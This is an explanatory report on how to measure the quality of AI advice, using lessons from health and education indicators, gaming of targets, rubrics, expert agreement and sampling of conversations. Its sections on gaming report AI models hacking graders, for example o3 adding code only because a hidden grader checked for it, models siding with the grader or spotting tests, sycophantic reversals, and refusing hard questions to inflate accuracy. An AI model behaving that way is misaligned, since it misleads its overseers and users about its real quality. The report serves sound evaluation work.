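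Routine records are quicker and cheaper than surveys, but they tend to leave out quality. Strong and colleagues describe a study of childbirth in Gombe State, Nigeria, in which researchers could calculate the cascade as far as the quality step using a research project's facility survey, but not using the government's routine data, which lacked the necessary information. Household and health facility surveys, however, take place only every three to five years, according to Marsh and colleagues.

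Politics probably mattered as well. A minister can open a school or drill a well within one term of office, and everyone can see it. Better teaching takes longer and is harder to claim credit for. Counts are also easy to inflate, and officials have over-reported enrolment and vaccinations when funding depended on the figures.

Counting access first was partly right. A school has to exist before anyone can learn there, and contact coverage sets an upper limit on effective coverage. That limit is informative while few people have access. For example, WHO now recommends at least eight contacts during pregnancy, and Sheffel and colleagues found that the share of women who had that many ranged from 0% in Senegal to 22% in Sierra Leone. Adjusting these figures for quality lowered them by only 3 percentage points on average, because they were already so low. But nearly all women have at least one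 check-up, and for that measure the contact figure hides most of the problem. An access indicator therefore gradually becomes less informative as access spreads, and the people who rely on it may not notice, because it keeps improving.

### Where the comparison with AI advice holds

A count of AI users is similar to service contact coverage, but cruder because it has no denominator. An enrolment rate divides the number of children in school by the number of all children of that age. OpenAI's count of weekly users isn't a coverage rate, because nobody knows how many people needed advice that week.

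Several of the later steps apply well to AI advice. FarmerChat's reply that avocado "was not in the app" is a failure of inputs, like a clinic running out of a drug. An answer that is correct but leaves out half of what the farmer needed is a failure of quality. Evaluators could also use tracers. Marsh and colleagues suggest that health services measure one complication, such as heavy bleeding after birth, because measuring all of them is impractical. A farming service could similarly track its advice on pesticide doses. Exley and colleagues' review found 64 inconsistent measures, so evaluators need to agree on the tracers and marking rules early, or their results won't be comparable.

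The step hardest to observe in health care is the easiest to observe with AI advice, and this is the biggest difference between them. Health researchers had to put an observer in the room, and staff may well have been more careful while someone was watching. An AI company can store every answer in full and choose a random sample afterwards, so the sampling can't affect the answers. It can also link each answer to the person who received it, whereas Sheffel and colleagues had to use an average for the region and type of clinic. Someone still has to decide whether each stored answer was right, but it is hard to argue that companies count users because nothing better is available.

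AI companies know less than health ministries do about both ends of the cascade. A household survey can find a mother who never took her feverish baby to a clinic. A chat log includes only people who asked, and only what they typed. If a farmer mistakes a fungal disease for insect damage and asks for an insecticide dose, the log may show a correct answer to the wrong question, while an adviser in the field might have noticed the fungus. A clinic may also see its patient again or take a blood test afterwards, but an AI company rarely has any such follow-up.

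AI services also change much faster than schools. Teaching in a country's schools improves or declines over years, so a three-year-old test is still a rough guide. A company can replace its model in an afternoon, as Google did for people with free Gemini accounts, and the old model's error rate may not apply to the new one. Any measure of AI advice needs a date and a model version, and someone has to repeat it far more often than every three to five years.

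Strong and colleagues observe that cascades have worked best for single conditions, such as tuberculosis or cataracts, where specialists could agree on the steps and the outcome. Care in pregnancy, which has more than 20 WHO recommendations, has already proved difficult. A general-purpose assistant answers questions on subjects as different as pregnancy, tax and crop disease, so a single cascade for the whole service would mean very little. Evaluators would have to build separate ones, probably starting with subjects that many people ask about, where a wrong answer does serious harm and experts already agree on the right one.

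## How indicators are gamed once something depends on them

A measure of quality may be accurate when researchers first use it but become misleading once funding, jobs or publicity depend on it. This happens through gaming, which means raising an indicator without improving what it is meant to measure.

Two laws describe the problem. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ..." (Goodhart 2006). The original case was the British government's failure to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, covers social statistics more generally. The more people use a quantitative indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort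 and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Goodhart's law describes how an indicator loses its meaning once something depends on it, and Campbell's law also covers the harm to the activity being measured. Both happened in an experiment around 1970 in Texarkana, in the southern United States, where schools agreed to pay teaching firms according to pupils' gains on a test. The firms taught pupils the answers to questions that would be on it. The scores no longer measured general learning, and the pupils had spent lesson time memorising answers.

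### False and selective reporting

The simplest way to game an indicator is to report a false number. Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared official records in Africa with household surveys, in which families have little reason to exaggerate. They used 46 surveys from 21 countries, according to the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*. On average, school enrolment grew by 3.1 percentage points more in the official records than in the surveys, which made official growth about a third higher. They found no such bias outside Africa.

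Kenya abolished fees in government primary schools in 2003 and began to pay the schools a grant per pupil. Head teachers who reported more pupils received more money and more teachers. Official enrolment jumped that year, while two independent surveys showed no rise, according to the Center for Global Development's *Seeing Like a State in Africa* (2013). Across the countries studied, the gap between official and survey figures was 2.4 points before governments abolished fees and grew by roughly 10 points afterwards. This timing suggests that the gap grew for reasons other than honest mistakes.

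Vaccination records had a similar problem. In 2000, Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines, offered African governments a fixed payment for each additional child vaccinated against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, based on the governments' own records. Sandefur and Glassman estimate that this led governments to overstate coverage by 5% across 41 countries. In this case governments misled a donor, but a ministry can also publish false figures in good faith if schools mislead it, as they did in Kenya.

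The documented problem with public AI leaderboards is that developers can publish genuine scores but leave out the disappointing ones. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, anyone can type a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. In its simulations, this could let a weaker family of models overtake a stronger one whose developer had submitted a single version.

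Suppose a company tests ten versions of a product by vote and picks the one with the highest score. The versions' true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, and chance in the voting adds an error with a standard deviation of 4. Scores then have a standard deviation of 5 (√(3² + 4²)), and if they follow a bell curve, the best of the ten will on average be 7.7 points above the mean. Only 9/25 of that lead, or 2.8 points, is better quality. The other 4.9 points are luck, and would on average disappear if the company repeated the test with new votes. Picking the top scorer is therefore a sensible way to improve the product, but its score tends to overstate how good the product is.

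### Leaving out the hard cases

An organisation can also improve its figures by changing which cases count. From 2001, the English health service gave each trust, a public body that runs hospitals or ambulances, a rating of up to three stars, and managers of low-rated trusts could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collected evidence on how the trusts responded.

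Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. But the share of calls they classified as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50% between services, and some patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases that had been classified as life-threatening. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours, so some kept them in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count towards the target, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

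There is also anecdotal evidence that surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients once hospitals published death rates. An AI company can similarly raise its assistant's measured accuracy by making it refuse difficult questions. Suppose that users ask 80 easy questions, of which the assistant gets 95% right, and 20 hard ones, of which it gets 40% right. It answers 84 of the 100 correctly. If it refuses all the hard ones, its accuracy on the questions it answers rises to 95%, but only 76 of the 100 questions get a correct answer.

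The refusals also prevent 12 wrong answers, which may well be worth losing eight right ones if the questions are about pesticide doses. Readers can judge this for themselves if the evaluator reports right answers, wrong answers and refusals as shares of all questions asked, but not if the evaluator reports only a single accuracy figure.

### Tampering with the test

Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for Chicago teachers who had cheated on behalf of their pupils, for example by changing answer sheets. They searched for classes where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where groups of pupils also gave the same unlikely answers to the same questions. These two patterns rarely occur together in honest classes. Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year.

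In 2002 the school system let researchers retest more than 100 classes a few weeks after the official exam, under conditions that ruled out cheating. The classes the researchers most suspected of cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, twice the city average. They lost 16.2 of those points on the retest, while classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains.

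Cheating also increased with the incentive to cheat. In 1996 the city began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon stopped promoting pupils who failed the test. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in average or better ones, whose schools were at little risk from the new rules.

An AI developer can get a similar result by training a model on a public set of test questions or on close copies of them. New questions of the same difficulty would reveal this, as the retest did in Chicago, because a model that has memorised answers will score worse on them. Keeping the test questions out of the training data, as Singh and colleagues did in Bihar, avoids this problem. But even a hidden test becomes less reliable with repeated use. A team that tries fifty versions of its model and keeps the one with the highest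 score has partly tuned the model to that test, although nobody on the team has seen a question.

Chatbot Arena can also be gamed. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which reviews the evidence, notes that closed commercial models took part in more of the Arena's comparisons than open models did. The closed models' developers therefore received more data about what voters like, and could tune their models to match.

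### Token compliance

India's Jan Dhan scheme, launched in August 2014, provides bank accounts for people who have none. Many of the accounts were empty, and a 2015 government statement, reproduced by the tax website TaxTMI, mentions a "special drive" by banks to reduce their number. The Indian Express, in *The One-Rupee Trick* (2016), found that bank staff were quietly paying one rupee, worth less than two US cents, into empty accounts, sometimes from their own allowances. Reporters checked passbooks in more than 25 villages and cities, and 20 branch managers and officials told them of pressure to show that the number of empty accounts was falling.

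The finance ministry said it would look into whether there had been a "misunderstanding at the branch level", according to the Press Trust of India's *FinMin to probe into bankers depositing money in Jan Dhan a/cs* (2016). It added that the scheme required no minimum balance. The government later told parliament that the banks denied telling their local agents to make such deposits (Lok Sabha, *Bank Mitras' and PMJDY*, 2017). Later that year, The Wire cited another Indian Express report that two of the banks had come close to admitting the practice to the finance ministry.

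The one-rupee deposits probably explain only a small part of the fall in empty accounts. India TV reports that the share of empty accounts fell from about 46% in August 2015 to 24% a year later. The Indian Express had found 10.5 million accounts with a balance of one rupee, out of about 243 million, according to The Wire's *Are Banks Under Pressure to Fudge Jan Dhan Accounts With Phantom Deposits?*. Even if bank staff had made all those deposits, the deposits would account for only about 4 of the 22 percentage points. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because staff sometimes deposited more than a rupee and one bank refused to release its data.

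The bigger problem is that the share of accounts with money in them was a poor measure of use to begin with. CGAP's *India's Push for Financial Inclusion* (2017) treated growth in that share as an early sign that the scheme might do better than previous ones. By August 2026 only about 10% of accounts were empty, but 26% were inoperative, according to figures in The Hitavada's *Every 4th Jan Dhan a/c inoperative; 5.72 crore have zero balance* (2026).

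AI models sometimes do something similar. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the training of OpenAI's o3. While writing a program, the model inserted unrelated text-processing code because a hidden grading file checked for it. Like the rupee, the code was really there but served no other purpose. A medical assistant could end every reply with "see a doctor" if its marking scheme gave a point for that phrase, even when the user had just seen one.

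### Gaming that nobody intends

The bank staff knew they were gaming an indicator, but an AI model can game one even when nobody at the company wants it to. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a grader (often another program) scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. If the grader gives high scores to undesirable behavior, that behavior becomes more common too. For example, users' thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

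Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, investigated a further possibility. A model might learn to act on what it believes the grader wants, even where its developers want something else. This is hard to detect, because the two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers separated them as follows:

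1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set, to give the two copies opposite beliefs.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.
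4. They subtracted the rate of broken promises in the second copy from the rate in the first.

A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. For a version of o3 from late in training, the rates were 87% and 9%, a difference of 78 percentage points. For an earlier version, they were 40% and 24%, a difference of 16 points. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The results changed much less during training when the documents set users against leadership, so training seems to have strengthened the grader's influence specifically.

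The results show that a model's good behaviour on a test may depend on what it has learned about the test. They don't show how often a public assistant gives bad advice to satisfy a grader, because these versions of o3 had received no safety training and the tests covered only coding tasks.

Which remedies work depends partly on whether the gaming is deliberate. The threat of dismissal may stop a head teacher from inventing pupils, but it does nothing about the luck in a winning score or a flaw in an automated grader. On the other hand, a developer can keep a test entirely out of a model's training, whereas every teacher knows that an exam is coming. Even then, the model may detect that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which models identified a stated grader preference as a trap and chose the answer they predicted the evaluators wanted.

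### When targets bring real improvement

Targets can work despite gaming. In England, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004, although more people were using them. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had reportedly waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The other three countries had similar health systems but lacked England's star ratings, so the comparison is good, except that the figures came from the hospitals themselves.

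Patient surveys provide a check on the official data. For 2002/03, most hospital trusts reported that 90% of emergency patients had been seen within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been. Two years later the figures were 96% and 77%. The official data exaggerated how good the service was, but patients also reported a clear improvement. Bevan and Hood concluded in 2006 that nobody knew how much of the reported progress was genuine. By 2009, Bevan was arguing in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that targets had brought real improvements in care.

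Jacob and Levitt earlier estimated that cheating accounted for no more than 10% of Chicago's test score gains between 1993 and 1999, according to The Chicago Reporter. Some of the remaining gains may have come from drilling pupils for the test rather than from better education.

### What makes an indicator harder to game

Independent data collection would have helped in many of these cases. Surveys exposed the false enrolment figures, and Chicago teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Gavi has ended its payment scheme and now uses the gap between official and survey figures to measure data quality. The Center for Global Development's *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (2014) reports that independent checks are not overly expensive. But independence is not enough, even leaving aside who pays the auditor. In India, for example, an auditor would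 have found each rupee where the bank reported it.

Staff could make the one-rupee deposits because faking the indicator cost almost nothing. A count of accounts that their owners had used in the past month would have been harder to inflate, since staff would have had to invent transactions every month. Similarly, a count of AI replies that include a warning is easy to raise without helping anyone. The share of farmers who mix the right dose is much harder to fake, provided someone watches them do it.

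An organisation that chooses its own denominator can leave out the hard cases. A target that covered all eye appointments would have removed the incentive to cancel follow-ups. Counting refused questions when measuring an AI's accuracy likewise removes the incentive to refuse hard ones. However, a complete denominator wouldn't have stopped the Kenyan head teachers, because they were adding pupils who did not exist.

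Unpredictable checks make it harder to prepare only for the measurement. Some English hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period when they knew the government would measure waiting times. Bevan and Hood recommend random checks, which they compare to speed cameras that may or may not be switched on. But secrecy wouldn't have prevented most of the cheating in Chicago. Jacob and Levitt found no more cheating when the city reused an old exam, which suggests that few of the teachers they caught had relied on knowing the questions in advance. Secrecy is probably more useful with AI models, which can memorise an entire test.

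Sharp thresholds make small manipulations worthwhile. A third of English ambulance trusts had "corrected" some response times to less than eight minutes, and a graph of the times shows a spike at that point. If the target had been for the average response time, changing 8 minutes 20 seconds to 7 minutes 50 would have gained them very little. Kenya's school grants had no threshold, but schools still exaggerated their pupil numbers because every extra pupil brought in money.

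Indicators are least likely to be gamed when nothing depends on them, but then they may not change what anyone does. The eight-minute ambulance target had existed since 1996, yet in 1999–2000 some services met it for only 40% of calls. After it became a key part of the star ratings, even the worst reached nearly 70%. One solution is to reward one measure and check it against another that carries no reward, as the patient surveys did for waiting times. For an AI service, the check could be a set of questions that the developer never uses to train models or to choose between them. Once the developer uses the set for either purpose, evaluators need a new one.

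## Deciding whether an answer is correct

Test questions are useful only once someone has decided what a right answer to each of them looks like. Evaluators usually do this in five steps:

1. They choose a reference, such as an official guideline, a law, the judgement of an expert panel or a later event.
2. They write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for marking an answer.
3. Two or more experts mark the same answers without seeing each other's marks.
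4. The evaluators measure how far the experts agree.
5. They settle the disagreements and rewrite any criterion that caused many of them.

The questions and their agreed answers or criteria make up a golden dataset. Sheng Chia and Ohlenburg recommend that teams use at least 30 to 50 items, have experts review the answers, and set a pass mark before launch. That many items is enough to find common faults but not rare, dangerous ones. If an assistant makes no dangerous errors in 50 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

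The best reference for checking an answer depends on the question. For a question about capital gains tax, it makes sense to use gov.uk, the British government's website, as the Open Data Institute (ODI) does when it checks chatbots' answers about public services. Forecasts can be checked against later events, but only in groups. If an assistant gives a 20% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast may still have been sound, so evaluators have to collect many such forecasts and see whether it rained about a fifth of the time.

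### A worked example

Suppose a parent in Britain asks how much paracetamol syrup (acetaminophen in the United States) to give a four-year-old with a fever, and the assistant replies, "Give 10 ml every four to six hours." The reference is the National Health Service's dosing table. For a child of four or five, the dose is 240 mg, or 10 ml of infant syrup, at most four times in 24 hours. A simple rubric might have four criteria:

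| Criterion | What the marker looks for | This reply |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 10 ml of infant syrup, with at least four hours between doses | Pass |
| Warnings | No more than four doses in 24 hours, and no other medicine that contains paracetamol | Fail |
| Fit to place and date | The strength of syrup, as sold where the parent lives, and the current age bands | Fail |
| Clarity | A dose the parent can measure without doing a calculation | Pass |

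Either failure could lead a parent to give too much. A parent who gives 10 ml every four hours will give six doses in 24 hours instead of four. Infant syrup contains 120 mg in 5 ml, but British pharmacies also sell a syrup for older children with 250 mg in 5 ml, and 10 ml of that is about twice the right dose. American children's syrup has 160 mg in 5 ml, so the right volume there is 7.5 ml. The date matters too, because Britain replaced its broad age bands with narrower ones in 2011 and old leaflets may still be online.

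The reply passes two of the four criteria, but a score of 50% would describe it poorly. Before marking, evaluators should decide which criteria an answer must pass. If the limit of four doses is one of them, this reply is wrong even if it is clear.

### Measuring and settling disagreement

Experts can seem to agree more than they do. Suppose two doctors mark the same 100 answers, each fails ten, and they give the same mark to 86. Two markers who each failed 10% of answers at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, allows for this:

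- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The doctors' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both doctors marked only three answers as wrong, and exactly one doctor marked another 14 as wrong. The error rate is therefore 3% if both doctors must fail an answer and 17% if one is enough.

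If one doctor has missed something, a short discussion will settle the disagreement. If the criterion is vague, the evaluators need to rewrite it. *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Arbour et al., 2025) describes how Adobe did this for an assistant that answers marketers' questions. Adobe's original categories required markers to judge whether an answer "looks wrong" to a user, but markers could disagree about who the user was. Markers now answer a series of narrower questions, and a decision tree converts their answers into a category. Experts step in when markers disagree.

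Sometimes, though, the doctors disagree because the medical evidence is unsettled. A majority vote would then mark as correct an answer that a different panel might have rejected. It is better to accept any answer that a substantial share of experts would defend, provided the answer mentions the dispute, and to report such questions separately.

### Hard cases

Advice that is right for most people who ask a question can be wrong for a particular user. The consumer group Which? found that ChatGPT called travel insurance mandatory for visits to countries in Europe's Schengen area. The law requires it only for people travelling on a visa, which UK residents don't need. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a test in which its staff put 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Several models presented rules from one part of the UK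 as if they applied everywhere. A golden dataset should therefore specify who is asking and where they live. It should also repeat some questions several times, each time with a different user and a different right answer.

Correct answers also go out of date. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, includes replies from late May 2025 in which ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply. Journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so later events could not make a correct answer count as wrong.

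Golden datasets need similar care. Adobe refreshes its test sets every quarter, which is probably often enough for software documentation but not for tax thresholds or the death toll of an earthquake. One round of testing can also mislead. In a separate trial, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months, and the chatbots sometimes gave a corrected answer days later.

Whether a refusal is an error depends on the question. An assistant should refuse some requests, and sometimes the right answer is that nobody knows yet. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini had offered an explanation in such a case. The rubric should specify for each question whether the assistant should answer, refuse or refer the user to a professional. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their study lists refusing a legitimate news question as an error, although the study's percentages exclude refusals.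 Excluding them made little difference because the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

Harmful omissions are easy to overlook because every sentence in the answer may be true. Experts are more likely to notice them if they list the essential points before reading any answers. But scoring answers against a long list favors long ones, and many farmers in Kenya found that FarmerChat's replies contained too much. The list should probably include only points that could change what the user does.

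Sometimes an assistant should ask a question before giving an answer. "What strength is printed on the bottle?" would fail a rubric that requires 10 ml because it contains no dose, yet it is a better reply than the one in the example. Evaluators can give credit for a necessary question, or they can supply the missing detail and grade the next reply. The second method takes longer but also catches an assistant that asks a good question and then ignores the answer.

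The user's question may also contain a mistake. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) altered details in questions about real news events. Models that had scored 88–96% on questions without false details scored 19–70% on these, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Models sometimes reject true premises too. When two broadcasters asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they hadn't been, although two had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days. Testing only false premises could therefore reward a model that disputes every premise.

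### What to count, and how to weigh it

Suppose 50 people each have five conversations with an assistant, each conversation contains four answers, and 40 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. The error rate per answer is 4%. If no conversation has more than one wrong answer, 40 of the 250 conversations (16%) contain an error. If all four answers are wrong in every conversation that has an error, only 10 conversations (4%) contain one. The share of users who receive at least one wrong answer could be anywhere from 4% to 80%.

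The error rate per answer is useful to developers comparing two models. For advice, the error rate per conversation is usually more relevant, because people tend to act on what they have learned by the end. This rate should be based on the final advice, so an error the assistant corrects before the conversation ends would not count. The error rate per user is the best guide to how many people are at risk, and it stops a few heavy users from dominating the result.

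Grading only a model's first answer misses errors it makes after a user disagrees. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026), research backed by UNESCO and University College London found that all 15 models it tested abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users disputed them.

Errors also differ in how much they matter. Adobe sorts them into three levels:

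- **Severity 0:** the answer looks right but is wrong.
- **Severity 1:** the answer looks wrong, and the user can't get a better one by rephrasing the question.
- **Severity 2:** the answer looks wrong, but rephrasing the question works.

Adobe aims to keep severity 0 errors below 5%, though Maharaj and colleagues don't publish the actual rates. The scheme suits a workplace tool, because errors that users don't notice may affect their decisions, while obvious ones waste time. But it ranks errors by how easily users can detect them, not by how much harm they do, so a plausible wrong dose and a plausible wrong opening time are both severity 0. A scheme for health or farming advice would also have to grade possible harm.

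Some evaluators combine the severity levels into a single weighted score, and the choice of weights can determine which assistant scores better. Suppose that, in 100 answers each, assistant A makes ten minor errors and assistant B makes three minor errors and one dangerous one. If a dangerous error counts as five minor ones, B does better, with 8 error points to A's 10. If it counts as ten, B has 13 points and A does better. Nobody can calculate the right weight from the data, so evaluators should publish the number of errors at each level as well as the total.

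### News answers

The EBU and BBC study shows how much the definition of an error matters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. In all, 271 journalists marked 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context. They counted an accuracy issue as "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

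The headline figure, 45%, is the share of answers with at least one significant issue. Including minor issues raises it to 81%, but only 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy. The most common problem was sourcing, which covers missing links and links that don't support the claim. The ranking of the assistants also depends on which problems are counted, as the counts in the study's appendix show. The first column of the table below excludes misquotation, which the journalists marked separately.

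| Share of answers with a significant issue | Facts | Sourcing | Context | Any criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 14% | 72% | 13% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 24% | 10% | 36% |
| Copilot | 18% | 15% | 23% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 15% | 10% | 30% |

Gemini was by far the worst assistant overall but made the fewest significant factual errors. The second column matters to readers who want to check claims at the source, while the first and third matter more to those who will read only the answer.

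Several features of the study could have raised or lowered its figures. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material, which few ordinary users would add. The journalists who marked the answers worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, although they didn't know which assistant had produced each answer. Project staff then checked the significant issues the journalists had recorded, which tends to lower the rate because it removes false alarms without adding errors the journalists missed.

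The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison over time. In the BBC's own set of answers, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that fall is probably real, but the fall in accuracy problems from 31% to 25% could be due to chance. No further round seems to have appeared in 2026, and the trade publication Advanced Television was still quoting the 2025 figures in July.

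The closest thing to an update is a February 2026 test by Suzgun and colleagues, which covered newer models and found much better results. They generated 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC News articles in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. The models have no doubt improved, but the test also defined errors far more narrowly. A model had to pick one detail from five options, and nobody graded its sources or what it left out. Without web search, models still got 51–61% right, far above the 20% expected from guessing. When the researchers removed the answer options in a smaller test, scores fell by 11–13% for the best systems and 16–17% on average.

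The use of the BBC article as the reference is also open to question. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89–91% elsewhere. The models often relied on English-language sources that gave different details from the BBC's Hindi report. Some of these answers may have been wrongly marked as errors, because another reputable source supported them.

A broad definition of failure can make an assistant look worse than most readers would expect. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in one test, 90% of chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error.

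### Health answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, uses a separate rubric for each conversation. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 doctors wrote the criteria for marking the model's final reply. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. A reply might earn points for telling the user to call an ambulance or for asking about other medicines, and lose them for recommending something unsafe. An AI grader, which makes mistakes of its own, decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is then:

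- score = (points earned − points lost) ÷ the most points a reply could earn

Suppose a rubric has positive criteria worth 10, 5 and 5 points and a negative one worth −8. A reply that meets the first two but triggers the penalty scores (10 + 5 − 8) ÷ 20, or 35%. A refusal that meets none of the criteria scores 0%, although the first reply might injure someone and the refusal might not. Good content can offset a dangerous error in the score, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to decide whether a service is safe.

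When the test was released, OpenAI's o3 scored 60%, meaning that it earned 60% of the available points on average, not that 60% of its replies were correct. The score is also not an estimate of quality in everyday use, because OpenAI created most of the conversations for the test, partly with language models. The method's strength is that doctors can tailor the criteria to each case. A reply that should have asked a question, or that left out an urgent warning, loses points that it would keep in a multiple-choice exam.

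### Advice that has no right answer

Many people ask for advice on questions that experts can't settle, such as whether to leave a job or when to sell a harvest. The best choice in such cases depends on what the person wants and how much risk they can bear, so measuring correctness might seem pointless.

Much of an answer can be marked right or wrong even when the final choice is up to the user. If a farmer asks whether to sell maize now or store it, a marker can check whether the answer gives the correct current price and usual seasonal rise, mentions selling only part of the crop, and warns about weevils and mould. The choice between a certain price today and a possibly higher one in March is up to the farmer. Experts could probably agree that an answer is flawed if it makes this choice without asking about the family's debts, even if they would make different choices themselves.

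The news study included some questions without a factual answer, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Journalists found a significant issue other than sourcing in 40% of answers to that question, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. They could assess the Orbán answers by checking the facts, the attribution of opinions and the balance of the context. The higher rate may partly reflect disagreement among the journalists, but the rate was even higher, at 47%, for "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", which does have a factual answer.

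Marking the parts still requires some value judgement, because someone has to decide which options and risks an answer must mention. An answer can push the user towards one choice even if every statement in it is true. One precaution is to recruit markers who disagree about the subject. For example, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a news benchmark modelled on the judgements of a bipartisan group of experts. If experts from both sides fail an answer for leaving out the same risk, their politics are unlikely to be the reason.

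## Estimating the error rate in real conversations

A golden dataset shows how well an assistant answers questions that evaluators chose. Its users ask other questions, often with details missing or a blurred photograph attached, and some subjects come up far more than others. To estimate how often users receive wrong answers, evaluators have to mark a sample of real conversations. The usual procedure has six steps:

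1. They define the population, for example all conversations in October 2026 in which someone in Kenya asked for farming advice. They leave out staff tests and record the model version.
2. They draw conversations from it at random. Complaints and answers with a thumbs down are useful for finding faults, but they can't give a rate.
3. They take extra conversations from groups where errors do the most harm or where traffic is small, and correct for this later.
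4. They remove names, phone numbers and other personal data, but keep what a marker needs, such as a child's age for a question about a dose.
5. Markers apply the standard that the experts have agreed.
6. They publish the error rate with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it.

For a simple random sample of n conversations, in which a share p contain an error, the usual 95% interval is:

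- p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If 40 of 1,000 sampled conversations contain an error, the estimated error rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many conversations. A sample of 1,000 is about as informative for a service with 16 million conversations as for one with 100,000. The interval is valid only if the conversations are independent. If a few heavy users supply many of them, the real uncertainty is larger.

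### Oversampling and reweighting

A simple random sample contains few cases of anything rare. If 2% of conversations are about pesticide doses, a sample of 1,200 will include about 24 of them, which is too few to estimate their error rate. Evaluators can instead decide in advance how many to mark in each group, as in this made-up example:

| Group | Share of all conversations | Marked | Wrong | Error rate |
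|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide doses | 2% | 400 | 32 | 8% |
| Other questions in small languages | 5% | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| Everything else | 93% | 500 | 15 | 3% |

Of the 1,200 marked conversations, 92 (7.7%) are wrong, but this rate is too high for the whole service because the sample includes so many difficult cases. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of traffic gives the correct estimate: 0.02 × 8% + 0.05 × 15% + 0.93 × 3% = 3.7%.

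The interval around that total is ±1.4 percentage points, wider than the ±1.1 that a simple random sample of the same size would give. In return, the evaluators know the error rate for pesticide doses to within 2.7 points. That trade would be reasonable for any subject where a wrong answer can injure someone.

Software usually has to sort the conversations into groups, and it will misplace some. The overall estimate is still valid, because a dose question in the wrong group still has a known chance of selection. But the error rate for dose questions covers only those the software recognised.

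Adobe tried an alternative to random sampling once its assistant had too many users for staff to mark every answer. Maharaj and colleagues converted each question and answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picked a weighted sample that closely resembled the full set. They tested this on conversations that people had already marked. A sample of 100 estimated the share of answers in each error category as accurately as 125 random ones, and 450 did as well as 640. This saves about a day of an expert's work.

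The method relies on errors being related to what a conversation is about. That probably holds for many faults, such as gaps in the documentation on one product. It may not hold for a misplaced decimal point, since the method treats answers that recommend 0.5 ml and 5 ml as almost the same in meaning. For rare and dangerous errors, random sampling within groups is the safer choice.

### Conversations missing from the log

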